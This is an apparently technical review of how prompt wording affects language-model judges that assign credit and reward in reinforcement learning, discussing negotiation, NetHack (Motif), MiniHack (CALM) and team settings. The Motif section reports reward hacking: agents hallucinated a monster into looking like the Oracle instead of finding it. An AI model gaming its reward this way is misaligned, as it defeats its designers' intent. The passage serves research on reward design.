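# Prompt sensitivity when language models assign credit and reward

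## How language models assign credit, and where the prompt enters

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes a situation, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Its rule for choosing actions is the policy, which training adjusts to maximize the total reward. In many tasks the reward comes late. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of late rewards from language model training: a mark for the final answer, a person's opinion of a whole response, and a pass or fail from a set of code tests.

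When a reward comes late, it is unclear which earlier actions earned it. Credit assignment is the task of deciding how much each action, step or agent contributed to an outcome. Researchers now use language models for part of this task. They describe in a prompt what the agent did, ask which action helped or how good a step was, and turn the answer into a reward. Rewording or reformatting the prompt can change the answer even when the question stays the same. This is called prompt sensitivity, and in credit assignment it can change the reward and, as a result, the policy the agent learns.

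### Credit for a single early action

Suppose an agent starts in a room with a key on the floor. At step 1 it can pick up the key or leave it. A gate then closes behind it, it walks along a corridor for eight steps, and at step 10 it tries a locked door. If it has the key, the door opens and the reward is 1; otherwise the reward is 0. The choice at step 1 determines the reward, but the reward arrives nine steps later and does not show which step caused it.

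A method that spreads the final reward evenly gives every step the same credit, however much it contributed to the result. GRPO, a training method that scores several answers to one query and rewards each relative to the group, gives the same credit to every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, calls this crude but workable for short answers. It works less well for agents that use tools over many turns. In one software-repair set-up, the agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. If the task fails, a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as the dozens of correct actions after it.

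Zhang also defines credit exactly, as the average reward when an episode continues with an action minus the average reward when it continues with a stated alternative. Both continuations start from the situation just before the action and follow the same rules afterwards. Picking up the key has a credit of 1 − 0 = 1 relative to leaving it. The fifth step has a credit of 0 relative to waiting one turn, since the door still opens.

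A language model that reads a log of the episode predicts what such reruns would show without performing them, so Zhang treats its verdicts as proxies until someone checks them against real continuations. Some logs lack the information needed for a verdict. If the door was unlocked all along and the log omits this, no reader can tell that the key was useless. Zhang also constructs a case in which two worlds produce identical logs, although the same action helps in one and harms in the other. A judge can therefore give the same verdict however the prompt is worded and still be wrong.

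### What researchers ask the model for

The judge is the language model that gives the verdict. In the simplest setup, it compares two states or two actions and picks the better one. *Navigating Noisy Feedback* (2024) uses this setup. A language model ranks states of an environment several times, and a learned function converts the rankings into scores. When the repeated rankings conflict, the scores are nearly equal and the reward carries little information.

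The judge can also score a step on its own, for example from 0 to 1. Such a score is called a process reward, meaning a reward for an intermediate step rather than the final result. Process rewards are common in training for mathematical reasoning. When an episode has failed, researchers may instead ask the judge to name the step that caused the failure. In the example above, the right reply would be "step 1, the agent left the key".

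The model can also write the reward function as code, which then computes rewards throughout training, so the model need not see the episodes. Because the code comes from a few calls at the start, any effect the prompt's wording has on it lasts for the whole run. When a model instead judges every step, it is prompted thousands of times, and some of its errors may cancel out.

Yang and colleagues list known weaknesses of models as judges, including biases towards answers in a certain position and towards long answers. A change of layout can trigger the position bias even when the wording of the question stays the same.

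### One prompt, from task description to training

The table follows a single prompt for the key and the door. The last column lists changes that don't alter the intended question.

| Stage | In the example | What can change |
|---|---|---|
| Task description | "The agent must get through the door at the end of the corridor." | Synonyms, sentence order, an added role such as "you are an expert player" |
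| Encoded observation | A numbered list of the ten steps | Separators, capitals, line breaks, tags or plain prose, order of the fields |
| Question | "Which step contributed most to the outcome?" | "Which action mattered most for the result?" |
| Answer format | A step number | A letter, a sentence, a structured record, reasoning before the answer |
| Parser | A program takes the first number in the reply | A stricter or looser search, a default for unreadable replies |
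| Reward | The named step receives 1, the others 0 | Scale, upper and lower limits, averaging over several replies |
| Training | An algorithm updates the policy | The seed, which fixes the random choices of the run |

The parser that reads the judge's reply can make the verdict appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose that one prompt wording produces the reply "Step 1" and another produces "Of the 10 steps, step 1 mattered most". Both replies pick step 1, but a parser that takes the first number rewards step 1 in the first case and step 10 in the second.

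When the policy is also a language model, a second prompt describes the situation to it and lists its possible actions. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) trained language models on one layout of that prompt and found that success fell by over 30 per cent under some other layouts, an effect they call prompt overfitting. Adding a training term that made the model's internal representations of the same situation more similar across layouts reduced the problem in most of their tests. The judge's prompt acts earlier, by affecting the reward from which the policy learns, so training the policy on more layouts does not make the judge less sensitive to its own prompt.

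### Rewording, format change and protocol change

A rewording changes the words of a prompt but is meant to keep the question the same. A format change keeps the content but changes its layout, order or encoding. A protocol change is larger and changes how the question is asked, such as whether the judge sees the whole log at once or one step at a time.

"Which step caused the failure?" and "Which step should the agent have done differently?" can have different right answers, even though they look like rewordings of each other. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts a change as meaning-preserving if it leaves the expected answer unchanged and removes nothing that a reader needs to reach it. A language model checked samples of the altered questions, three expert annotators checked the riskiest kinds, and 99.8 per cent of the judged cases kept all crucial information.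 This criterion requires an answer key, which credit assignment often lacks, so whether two prompts ask the same thing remains partly a matter of judgment.

Protocol changes raise a different difficulty because they can change what information the judge has. A judge given only step 1 has no information about the locked door ahead. If it gives the key a low score at that point and a high score after being given the full log, both scores may be reasonable, and the difference is weak evidence of instability.

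### What general research on prompt sensitivity has found

Much of the early evidence concerns models that answer test questions. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a grammar of plausible prompt layouts that varied only in separators, spacing, capitals and the numbering of options, then sampled ten layouts for each of 53 tasks. The median gap between the best and worst layout was 7.5 percentage points of accuracy, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76 points. Sensitivity to layout persisted in larger models, with more worked examples in the prompt, and after training on instructions.

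Romanou and colleagues tested later models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. For each kind of prompt change, they took the worst drop in score and averaged it over the benchmarks. Typos, split words and similar damage lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.5 by about 6.5 points and that of GPT-5, in its August 2025 version with minimal reasoning, by about 9.3. Paraphrases lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by only 0.4 points and those of most of the open models by about one point or less, but they lowered GPT-5's by 5.7. Stray quotation marks, spaces or line breaks around the prompt lowered the score of the small model Llama 3.1 8B by 21.6 points. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss on three word-level changes only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

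Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) raise a serious objection to such results in *Flaw or Artifact?*, arguing that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are marked. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates, and marked the answers both by the usual mechanical methods and with a language model that compared each answer with the correct one. On one science benchmark, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates under mechanical marking, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The standard deviation was 0.005 when the language model marked the answers. A carefully built mechanical marker for mathematics did about as well, which supports their argument.

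For credit assignment, this is a good reason to check the parser before concluding that the judge is at fault. It doesn't settle the matter, because their marker was given the correct answer and a judge of credit usually isn't. Their own human annotation also found that the answer's correctness was the same under all 12 templates for only 73 per cent of the sampled questions, so a stable average can hide unstable answers. Flips in both directions cancel out in a benchmark average, but in training each verdict is a reward, so a flip pushes one update in the wrong direction.

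A measure based on individual answers is therefore more suitable than accuracy. *What Did I Do Wrong?* (Errica, Sanvito and colleagues, 2025) defines sensitivity as the change in a model's predictions across rephrasings of a prompt. Sensitivity can be calculated without correct answers, so it can be used where nobody knows the true credit.

### Call variation and the wording effect

Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same judge can answer the same prompt differently on two occasions. This difference is called call variation. The wording effect is the change in a judge's answers caused by rewording the prompt, excluding call variation.

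Wording effects are easy to confuse with random variation between calls. Suppose a judge names step 1 in 80 per cent of calls and step 10 in the other 20 per cent, whichever of two wordings it receives. The wording has no effect, but someone who sends each wording once will get different verdicts 32 per cent of the time (2 × 0.8 × 0.2), just as often as with two calls that use the same wording. If the second wording instead lowers the share for step 1 to 50 per cent, there is a wording effect, but detecting it requires repeated calls with each wording.

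Romanou and colleagues estimate that altered prompts account for up to half of the variance in a model's correctness. They acknowledge that this is an upper limit, because they ran each altered prompt once and the estimate therefore includes any variation between identical calls. Zhang recommends measuring this variation when rerunning an episode by repeating nominally identical branches and using the spread among them as the noise floor.

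### What it means for a result to hold again

Reproducibility covers several claims. The narrowest is that rerunning the same prompt, model and task gives the same result. But the model's output can vary between calls, and the result can vary with the training seed, so a single run is weak evidence even for this claim.

A broader claim is that the result holds with a new wording or a new backbone, the language model (with its version and numerical precision) on which a method runs. Sclar and colleagues found that prompt layouts that worked well for one model often did not work well for another. When one of two LLaMA-2 models led by at least two points under one layout, there was about a 14 per cent chance that the other led by at least two points under a different layout. A prompt tuned on one backbone may therefore lose its advantage on another.

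The broadest claim is that the result carries over to a new domain, such as from a grid game to mathematics. Stability across prompts in one domain is a poor guide to stability in another. In *Brittlebench*, prompt changes accounted for over half of the variance in correctness on the general-knowledge test MMLU and the science test GPQA, while question difficulty accounted for most of it on four other benchmarks.

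### Potential-based shaping and its guarantee

One way of using a judge's scores limits the harm a bad prompt can do. It builds on an older problem with reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) retells a 1998 experiment in which researchers rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward on every lap.

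Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that rules this out. Give every state s a score Φ(s), its potential. For a move from state s to state s′, add the reward

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward loses value with each step of delay. Whatever the agent gains by entering a state it pays back on leaving. Over an episode that runs from s₀ to sₙ the discounted extra rewards add up to γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀), and if the final state has potential zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. No action can change that sum, so the policy that was best before is still best.

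In the example, suppose γ is 1 and the judge scores any state with the key at 0.9, any state without it at 0.1, and the end at zero. Picking up the key adds 0.8 at once, the walk adds nothing, and the last step subtracts 0.9. Leaving the key adds nothing until the last step, which subtracts 0.1. Both totals are −0.1, so the real reward still determines which choice is better. If another wording produces scores of 0.6 and 0.3, the early reward for picking up the key shrinks from 0.8 to 0.3, but the two totals still match. Even a judge that reversed the scores would not change the best policy, though it would steer the agent away from the key at first.

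The guarantee thus covers the best policy but not learning speed. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that speed varies with the choice of potential. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains why. For several common algorithms, shaping has the same effect on learning as changing the initial estimates of how good each action is. A poorly worded prompt is then equivalent to poor initial estimates, which enough training can correct, but a run that stops early may still end with a worse policy.

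The guarantee also has conditions that a working system can break:

- The final state must have potential zero. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) describes how episodes that end in states with other potentials can change which policy is best. When a program learns the potential from data, nothing in the learning ensures the zero, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises designers to impose it.
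- The judge's replies must be usable scores. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) warns that the shaping is no longer strictly potential-based once more than about 1 per cent of them are malformed or out of range.
- The same prompt must score both states in the formula. If one wording scores s and another scores s′, what the agent pays back no longer matches what it gained.

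Most importantly, the reward must have this form. A bonus of 1 for whichever step the judge names does not have this form, and neither do the general reward programs that a language model writes in Text2Reward and Eureka. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* notes that a bad output in those systems can change which policy is best.

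## Two early tests of rewording, in a negotiation game and in NetHack

Two papers from 2023 trained agents on rewards from a prompted language model and tested the effect of changing the prompt. In a negotiation game, the model's judgments stayed mostly accurate under several kinds of prompt change. In NetHack, rewording the prompt made no clear difference on one task but led the agent to a completely different solution on another. Neither paper used potential-based shaping, so a change in the model's answers could change which policy was best.

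### Judging whether a negotiator is stubborn

Some goals, such as bargaining stubbornly, are easy to recognize but hard to write as a reward formula. In *Reward Design with Language Models*, Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023) let the user give a few examples of the desired behaviour, then asked a language model whether the agent's behaviour fitted them. They used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's answers.

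The most demanding of Kwon and colleagues' three tasks was DealOrNoDeal, a game in which two players, Alice and Bob, divide some books, hats and balls. Each player has private values for the items. The players exchange proposals, and both score zero if they fail to agree. Alice was the agent in training, and Bob was a fixed program. The researchers rewarded Alice for negotiating in a chosen style, regardless of her score. For example, they counted her as stubborn if she repeatedly made the same proposal.

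The prompt had four parts:

- a description of the task;
- the user's objective, given as three sample negotiations, each with a yes or no answer on whether Alice had shown the style and a short explanation;
- the negotiation that Alice had just finished, converted to text;
- a question asking whether Alice had negotiated in that style.

A parser searched the reply for "Yes" or "No" and converted the answer to a reward of 1 or 0. In the rare cases with neither, the researchers dropped the episode from both the training and the accuracy figures. The judge gave one verdict on the whole negotiation, so the training algorithm still had to assign credit among Alice's proposals.

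Kwon and colleagues defined each style precisely, withheld the definitions from the judge, and used them to check its verdicts. Averaged over four styles and three seeds, the labelling accuracy (their term for the share of correct verdicts during training) was 0.90 for the judge and 0.50 for a small neural network that learned from the same three examples.

They then varied the prompt for the stubborn style, changing one part at a time.

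| Part changed | Variants | Labelling accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | Original prompt | 0.97 |
| Keyword | "Headstrong", "Obstinate" or "Froward" in place of "Stubborn" | 0.91 |
| Sample negotiations | New samples with mixed, all positive or all negative answers | 0.93 |
| Explanations | Two other plausible sets, or no explanations | 0.79 |
| Small network, for comparison | Same three examples, no prompt | 0.58 |

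Every variant of the prompt did better than the small network. Kwon and colleagues concluded that the judge can be "quite robust" to different prompts and that the quality of the explanations seemed to matter most.

Replacing the keyword is the closest of these changes to a pure rewording, although "froward" is a rare word with a slightly different meaning. The drop from 0.97 to 0.91 triples the error rate, from 3 to 9 verdicts in 100. If both prompts had been used on the same negotiations, between 6 and 12 verdicts in 100 would have differed, depending on how many errors they shared.

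The figure for explanations is harder to interpret because it combines the results of rewriting them and removing them. If accuracy had stayed at 0.97 with the two rewritten sets, an accuracy of about 0.43 without explanations would be enough to produce the average of 0.79, so the average alone doesn't show that rewriting an explanation does any harm. Removing an explanation clearly can reduce accuracy. In the Ultimatum Game, where one player accepts or rejects another's split of some money, Kwon and colleagues gave the judge a single example, and labelling accuracy fell by about 32 per cent on average when they removed its explanation.

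They also tried removing the task description in the Ultimatum Game. Accuracy rose by about 8 per cent when the prompt contained one example with an explanation, and fell by about 4 per cent when it contained ten examples without explanations. They drew no firm conclusion about whether the description helps.

### Turning game messages into a reward

NetHack is a difficult game in which a player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and collects objects. Each game generates a new dungeon, and an episode can last tens of thousands of steps. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) used a language model to reward an agent for events during an episode. Their method, also called Motif, has three stages.

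About 10 to 20 per cent of NetHack's screens show a short text message, such as "The door opens." The researchers recorded about 10 million observations from agents at different levels of skill and drew 500,000 pairs from them. For each pair, they asked the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2 which message showed more progress in the game. The model first had to write out background knowledge about NetHack and analyse both messages, and then answer 1, 2 or none. The researchers used a search pattern to extract the answer. If that failed, they asked the model once more, and they discarded the pair after a second failure.

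**Reward training.** A small neural network then learned a score r for each message, so that the scores matched the judge's preferences as closely as possible. The formula linking scores to preferences is

P(a preferred to b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

If message a scores one point higher than message b, the formula gives a 73 per cent chance that the judge prefers a. An answer of "none" counts as half a preference for each message and pulls their scores together. Klissarov and colleagues then set the reward to zero for every message below the median score. They divided the remaining scores by N³, where N is the number of times the message has appeared in the episode. A message's reward therefore falls to an eighth the second time it appears, which discourages the agent from repeatedly triggering the same event.

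The agent learned by trial and error from a weighted sum of the message reward and the game's own reward. In some experiments, the researchers left out the game's reward. The agent did not query Llama 2 during this stage, so the prompt's wording could affect it only through the message scores.

The message reward gives credit early. The highest-scoring messages included "You find a hidden door" and "You descend the stairs", which describe events that often lead to progress later. Agents trained only on this reward reached a higher game score than agents trained on the game score itself. The message scores also showed the familiar bias towards longer texts.

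### The default and the reworded prompt

To test sensitivity to wording, Klissarov and colleagues wrote a second prompt they called "semantically very similar" to the default. They had Llama 2 re-annotate the same pairs with it, then trained new agents. The table shows the main differences between the prompts. The default prompt's closing question is quoted here from *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024), which reused the prompt and printed it in full.

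| Part of the prompt | Default | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the texts | "gameplay descriptions" | "gameplay messages" |
| Analysis | "an analysis describing the semantics" | "a summary describing the meaning and obvious effect" |
| Evidence | "strictly using information" | "strictly using factual information" |
| Uncertainty | No instruction | "Comment on uncertainty." |
| Choice | "make some progress towards the goal" | "show improvement with respect to the goal" |
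| No preference | "You could also say" none | "Under high uncertainty you could also say" none |
| Format | No warning | "You have to absolutely comply with this format." |

Both prompts gave the judge the same hint, to prefer agents that maximize the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs. The hint came before the analysis in the default prompt and after it in the reworded one.

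Some of these changes go beyond rewording. Asking a judge to comment on uncertainty could change how often it answers "none", which would alter the message scores even if its assessment of each message stayed the same. The researchers made all the changes at once, so their test can't show which one mattered.

The two prompts produced no significant difference in performance on the score task, where the agent tries to get as many game points as possible. This held with and without the game's own reward.

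The oracle task had a very different result. The agent receives a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives more than five levels down in the dungeon. With the default prompt and the game's reward combined, agents succeeded about 30 per cent of the time, on a task where no earlier method had made progress without human demonstrations. But they almost never went below the first level. They had learned to do the following:

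1. Survive, often for thousands of turns, until a monster called a yellow mold appears.
2. Kill it and eat its corpse, which causes hallucinations.
3. Find another monster and avoid attacking it, since under hallucination monsters take on the appearance of other characters.
4. Wait until the monster looks like the Oracle, at which point the program records the task as complete.

Agents trained with the reworded prompt went down through the dungeon to look for the real Oracle, as the designers had intended.

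The shortcut is an example of reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among 26 accounts of unexpected behaviour by AI systems. Agents that learned only from the game's reward never found the shortcut. Klissarov and colleagues argue that the message reward gave the agent new abilities, such as surviving for a long time, that it could use to exploit a weakness in the task. They call this "misalignment by composition", because each reward led to acceptable behaviour on its own and the problem appeared only when they combined the two.

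They also ran a version of the task that ignored any success during hallucination. Motif still solved it, though less often. A message reward can therefore help the agent solve the task as intended once the shortcut no longer counts as success, which makes it hard to call one prompt safe and the other unsafe.

### Model size, game knowledge and deliberate steering

Klissarov and colleagues also compared Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters as the judge. When the task was to reach the third dungeon level, agents trained with larger judges had higher success rates. On the oracle task, agents trained with the 70-billion model succeeded much more consistently than those trained with either smaller model.

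This effect of size did not hold when Zheng and colleagues reran Motif's published code with the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, a later model. Over five seeds, they found no significant difference between the two on either the score task or the oracle task. They concluded that the smaller model was good enough to judge messages on these tasks. A newer small model may know more about NetHack than an older one of similar size, but their experiment did not test this.

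Another experiment removed the hint about monsters, gold and stairs, so the judge had to rely on its own knowledge of good play. The agents still performed well on the score task, but they did significantly better with the hint. Removing the hint takes information away from the judge, so this was not a test of rewording.

The researchers then changed the goal on purpose. In each new prompt, they told the judge to favour one kind of behaviour and never to prefer certain others. They trained agents with five seeds for each prompt and compared them with agents trained with the prompt that had no hint.

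| Behaviour favoured | Change in that behaviour | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting gold | +106% gold | 64% to 157% |
| Going down the dungeon | +17% descents | 9% to 26% |
| Fighting monsters | +150% kills | 140% to 161% |

All three intervals exclude zero, so the prompts changed what the agents did. Some side effects came from taking the goal literally. For example, the prompt that favoured combat raised the reward for attacking the player's own pet, which the default prompt had discouraged.

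Zheng and colleagues later obtained a similar result with Llama 3.1 8B. Their judge labelled single messages as helpful or unhelpful during training, instead of comparing pairs. One prompt favoured gold over combat and another favoured the reverse, and the resulting agents had clearly different habits. To achieve this, they changed the labels on the worked examples inside the prompt as well as the statement of the goal.

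Steering works only if the judge's output depends on the prompt's wording. It is hard to make that output change a lot when the user's goal changes but only a little when the phrasing alone does. The oracle test suggests that Motif did not always achieve this.

### Why the two papers reached different conclusions

Kwon and colleagues measured labelling accuracy, while Klissarov and colleagues looked at what agents did after training. Kwon and colleagues' other results show that labelling accuracy is a poor guide to what an agent learns.

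When GPT-2, a much smaller model, replaced GPT-3 as the judge, the labels were about 15 per cent less accurate and the resulting agents were about 49 per cent less accurate. For a "versatile" negotiating style, GPT-3 and the small network were about equally accurate, but GPT-3 produced much better agents. The network answered "no" 96 per cent of the time. That was usually correct, because the agent rarely negotiated in a versatile way, but it gave the agent almost no examples of success to learn from.

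Agents can also score higher than the labelling. On simple two-player games with four possible outcomes, labelling accuracy averaged only 0.61 while the agents reached 0.88. An agent needed to learn just one correct outcome, whereas the judge had to identify correct outcomes without including any wrong ones. Labelling accuracies of 0.91 or 0.79 under a changed prompt therefore do not show how the agents would have behaved, and Kwon and colleagues reported no agent results for those prompts.

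Motif's judge also had the harder question. The negotiation judge had a definite rule for stubbornness that a reader could check against the transcript, and three worked examples showed it what to look for even when the keyword changed. Motif's judge had no examples and saw only two short messages without the surrounding game. There is no agreed answer to whether "You kill the newt!" shows more progress than "You find a hidden passage." Wording can influence the verdict more when the right answer is unclear.

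This can't explain why Motif's two tasks gave different results. Neither prompt mentioned the Oracle, and the researchers used the same 500,000 pairs throughout. So for each prompt, the judge's preferences were the same on both tasks. The tasks differed in the game's own reward and in what the agent could do to earn it.

Klissarov and colleagues suggest that the score task is more forgiving because many kinds of play lead to a good score, while the oracle task defines success narrowly. The scaling of the rewards may be another reason. On the oracle task, they multiplied the game's reward of 50 by 10 and the message reward by 0.1. A message that scored one standard deviation above the average would earn about 0.1 on its first appearance. Finding the Oracle once earned 500, as much as about 5,000 such messages. If the message reward mainly affects which route the agent discovers first, and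 the large reward then reinforces that route, a small difference in message scores could lead to a completely different solution.

The score task may also have hidden some differences. The researchers compared the two prompts on this task only by score, and two agents can reach the same score by playing differently. Gold, kills and dungeon depth, which the researchers recorded in other experiments, would have been a better test of whether rewording changed the agents' behaviour.

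### How much evidence there is

Each conclusion rests on a small number of prompts, and the most striking one has no stated number of seeds.

| Finding | Prompts and models | Seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Judge fairly robust in DealOrNoDeal | Original and three variants of each part, for one style; one model | 3 |
| No significant difference on the score task | Two prompts; one model | Not stated |
| Different solutions on the oracle task | Two prompts; one model | Not stated |
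| Larger Llama 2 judges do better | One prompt; three models | Not stated |
| Deliberate steering works | Three goals; one model | 5 |
| No effect of size with Llama 3.1 | One prompt; two models | 5 |

Klissarov and colleagues report using ten seeds for their main results and five for the steering experiments, but do not say how many they used for the rewording test. The number matters because agents trained with the same prompt may settle on different solutions by chance. Agents trained on the message reward killed their pet 33 per cent of the time, with a spread of 25 percentage points. If that spread is between seeds, as it is in the paper's main results, behaviour varied widely under a single prompt. On the oracle task, whether an agent happens to meet a yellow mold at the right moment could add to this variation.

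Random variation could also enter before the agent starts to learn. Klissarov and colleagues ran Llama 2 at a temperature of 0.1, so its answers to the same prompt can vary, and the network that learns the message scores starts from random values. They did not report how many of the 500,000 preferences changed between the two prompts, or how many would have changed if they had run the default prompt again. Without those figures, readers cannot separate the effect of the wording from variation between repeated calls.

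The oracle result is therefore good evidence that agents from two similar prompts can end up with very different solutions. It is weaker evidence that the wording caused the difference, and it doesn't show how often rewording would have this effect.

Zheng and colleagues later repeated parts of the method and found that judging single messages during training matched Motif on every task they tried except the oracle task, where it still did well. They changed both the form of the question and when the judge answered it, so their comparison can't isolate the effect of either. They also reported success on the oracle task without saying how many agents had reached the real Oracle.

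Klissarov, Hjelm and colleagues (2024), in *On the Modeling Capabilities of Large Language Models for Sequential Decision Making*, applied the same kind of pairwise judgment to web tasks, a word game, NetHack and robot control. They note that the rewards depend on the prompt, which they wrote to favour states that contribute to progress. In a small grid world with a key, a locked door and a goal, their reward model gave credit for picking up the key and opening the door, and the agent learned much faster than one rewarded only at the goal.

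There appears to be no published repeat of the oracle comparison with more wordings, another backbone or a stated number of seeds.

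## Asking a model which move helped, in MiniHack and in cooperative teams

In NetHack, Motif used a language model to compare pairs of short messages, without asking what a particular move had contributed. Two later methods put that question in the prompt. In CALM (Credit Assignment with Language Models), the model judges whether a move completed a useful part of the task. In LCA (LLM-guided Credit Assignment), it judges whether one team member's move helped the team. The CALM paper varied the prompt in several ways but trained no agents, and the LCA paper trained agents but tested no alternative wordings, so neither shows how the wording affects trained agents.

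### CALM and its annotated dataset

*Assessing the Zero-Shot Capabilities of LLMs for Action Evaluation in RL* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) tested CALM on KeyRoom, a task in MiniHack, a set of small environments based on NetHack. The agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. The game gives a reward of 1 at the goal and nothing before it.

CALM gives an agent extra rewards during a task. A language model judge splits the task into subgoals, such as picking up the key. It then receives one transition, meaning the screen before and after a move, and outputs true or false for each subgoal. The agent receives a bonus for each subgoal marked true.

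The researchers collected a balanced set of 256 transitions from an agent that moved at random. The agent achieved a subgoal in 171 of them, split about evenly between picking up the key and unlocking the door, and did neither in the other 85. A human annotator answered the same prompts as the models to provide the reference answers. The models always chose the most likely next token, which removes most of the variation between repeated calls.

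Pignatelli and colleagues' scores measure the quality of the labels. They ran no reinforcement learning experiments, so the effect of those labels on an agent is unknown.

### Scores under twelve prompt conditions

The prompt contained either the full 21-by-79-character game screen or a 9-by-9 crop around the agent. It either supplied the two subgoals or asked the judge to propose its own. By default, a space separated the cells of the map. One variant removed these spaces, and another added the name of the agent's action.

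The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and combine precision (the share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of real successes that the judge finds).

| Screen, subgoals | Layout | Mixtral 8x7B | Gemma 7B | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Command R | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full, supplied | Default | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.00 |
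| Full, supplied | No spaces | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Full, supplied | Action added | 0.83 | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Cropped, supplied | Default | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.76 |
| Cropped, supplied | No spaces | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| Cropped, supplied | Action added | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
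| Full, judge's own | Default | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.00 |
| Full, judge's own | No spaces | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| Full, judge's own | Action added | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Cropped, judge's own | Default | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.47 |
| Cropped, judge's own | No spaces | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
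| Cropped, judge's own | Action added | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.53 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.42 |

Removing the spaces is the only change here that affects format alone. The spaces were meant to make each map cell a separate token; without them, a model may receive several cells as one token. With the full screen and supplied subgoals, removing the spaces reduced the successes Llama 3 70B found from 85 to 15 out of 171. With the cropped screen, the same change slightly improved its score.

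Across the 28 comparisons of a model's score with and without spaces, the score fell in 16, rose in 9 and stayed the same in 3. The median change was 0.06, but three changes were close to 0.5. A researcher who tested only one or two of these combinations could easily have concluded that the layout hardly matters.

The other variations change the information given to the judge. Naming the action raised Mistral 7B's score from 0.48 to 0.67 on the full screen with supplied subgoals, but lowered Llama 3 70B's from 0.66 to 0.46. Cropping the screen improved Gemma 2B's score when the subgoals were supplied, but Llama 3 8B's fell from 0.80 to 0.45 when it had to propose its own subgoals. None of the twelve conditions rewords the question, so they don't directly measure the effect of wording.

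### Why a high score can mean a bad reward

A judge that always answered "true" would have an F1 score of 0.80, because two thirds of the transitions contain a success. Only 11 of the 84 scores in the table are higher. The two Llama models scored 0.82 and 0.80 when they proposed their own subgoals on the full screen, though Pignatelli and colleagues describe this as close to human performance.

When Llama 3 70B was given subgoals, it made 88 positive verdicts, 3 of which were wrong. When it proposed its own subgoals, it made 231, and 66 were wrong.

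In real play, successes are much rarer than in this dataset. Suppose one move in 100 achieves a subgoal. At these error rates, over 1,000 moves, the judge would give about 5 deserved bonuses and 35 undeserved ones with supplied subgoals. With its own subgoals, it would give about 10 deserved bonuses and 770 undeserved ones, although that condition has the better F1 score.

Some of the 66 errors may be differences of opinion about what counts as a subgoal, and Pignatelli and colleagues accept that the comparison can be unfair. But the agent would still receive the bonus. In one printed reply, Llama 3 70B lists "avoid obstacles" as a subgoal and marks it as achieved because the agent did not hit a wall. An agent could collect a bonus for this by wandering around the first room forever. CALM's bonus is not potential-based, and the researchers say the shaping they consider need not preserve the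 best policy.

With supplied subgoals, most errors were missed successes. On the full screen, Llama 3 70B, Llama 3 8B and Command R found 85, 83 and 83 of the 171 successes, or about half. A judge that recognized every picked-up key and no unlocked door would get the same result. The prompt's wording may have caused this. Pignatelli and colleagues describe the second subgoal as unlocking the door, but their sample prompt reads "open the door", and an unlocked door can still be shut. They do not break the errors down by subgoal, so this is a guess, but changing that one word in the prompt would test it.

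### How LCA gives each teammate its own reward

In a team, credit must also be divided between agents. If one agent helps and another gets in the way during the same step, a judge that ranks the team's situation as a whole may find no improvement, and neither agent learns anything. *Speaking the Language of Teamwork* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proposed LCA to avoid this, and Lin's master's thesis, *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Error-Prone Language Models* (2025), explains the method in detail.

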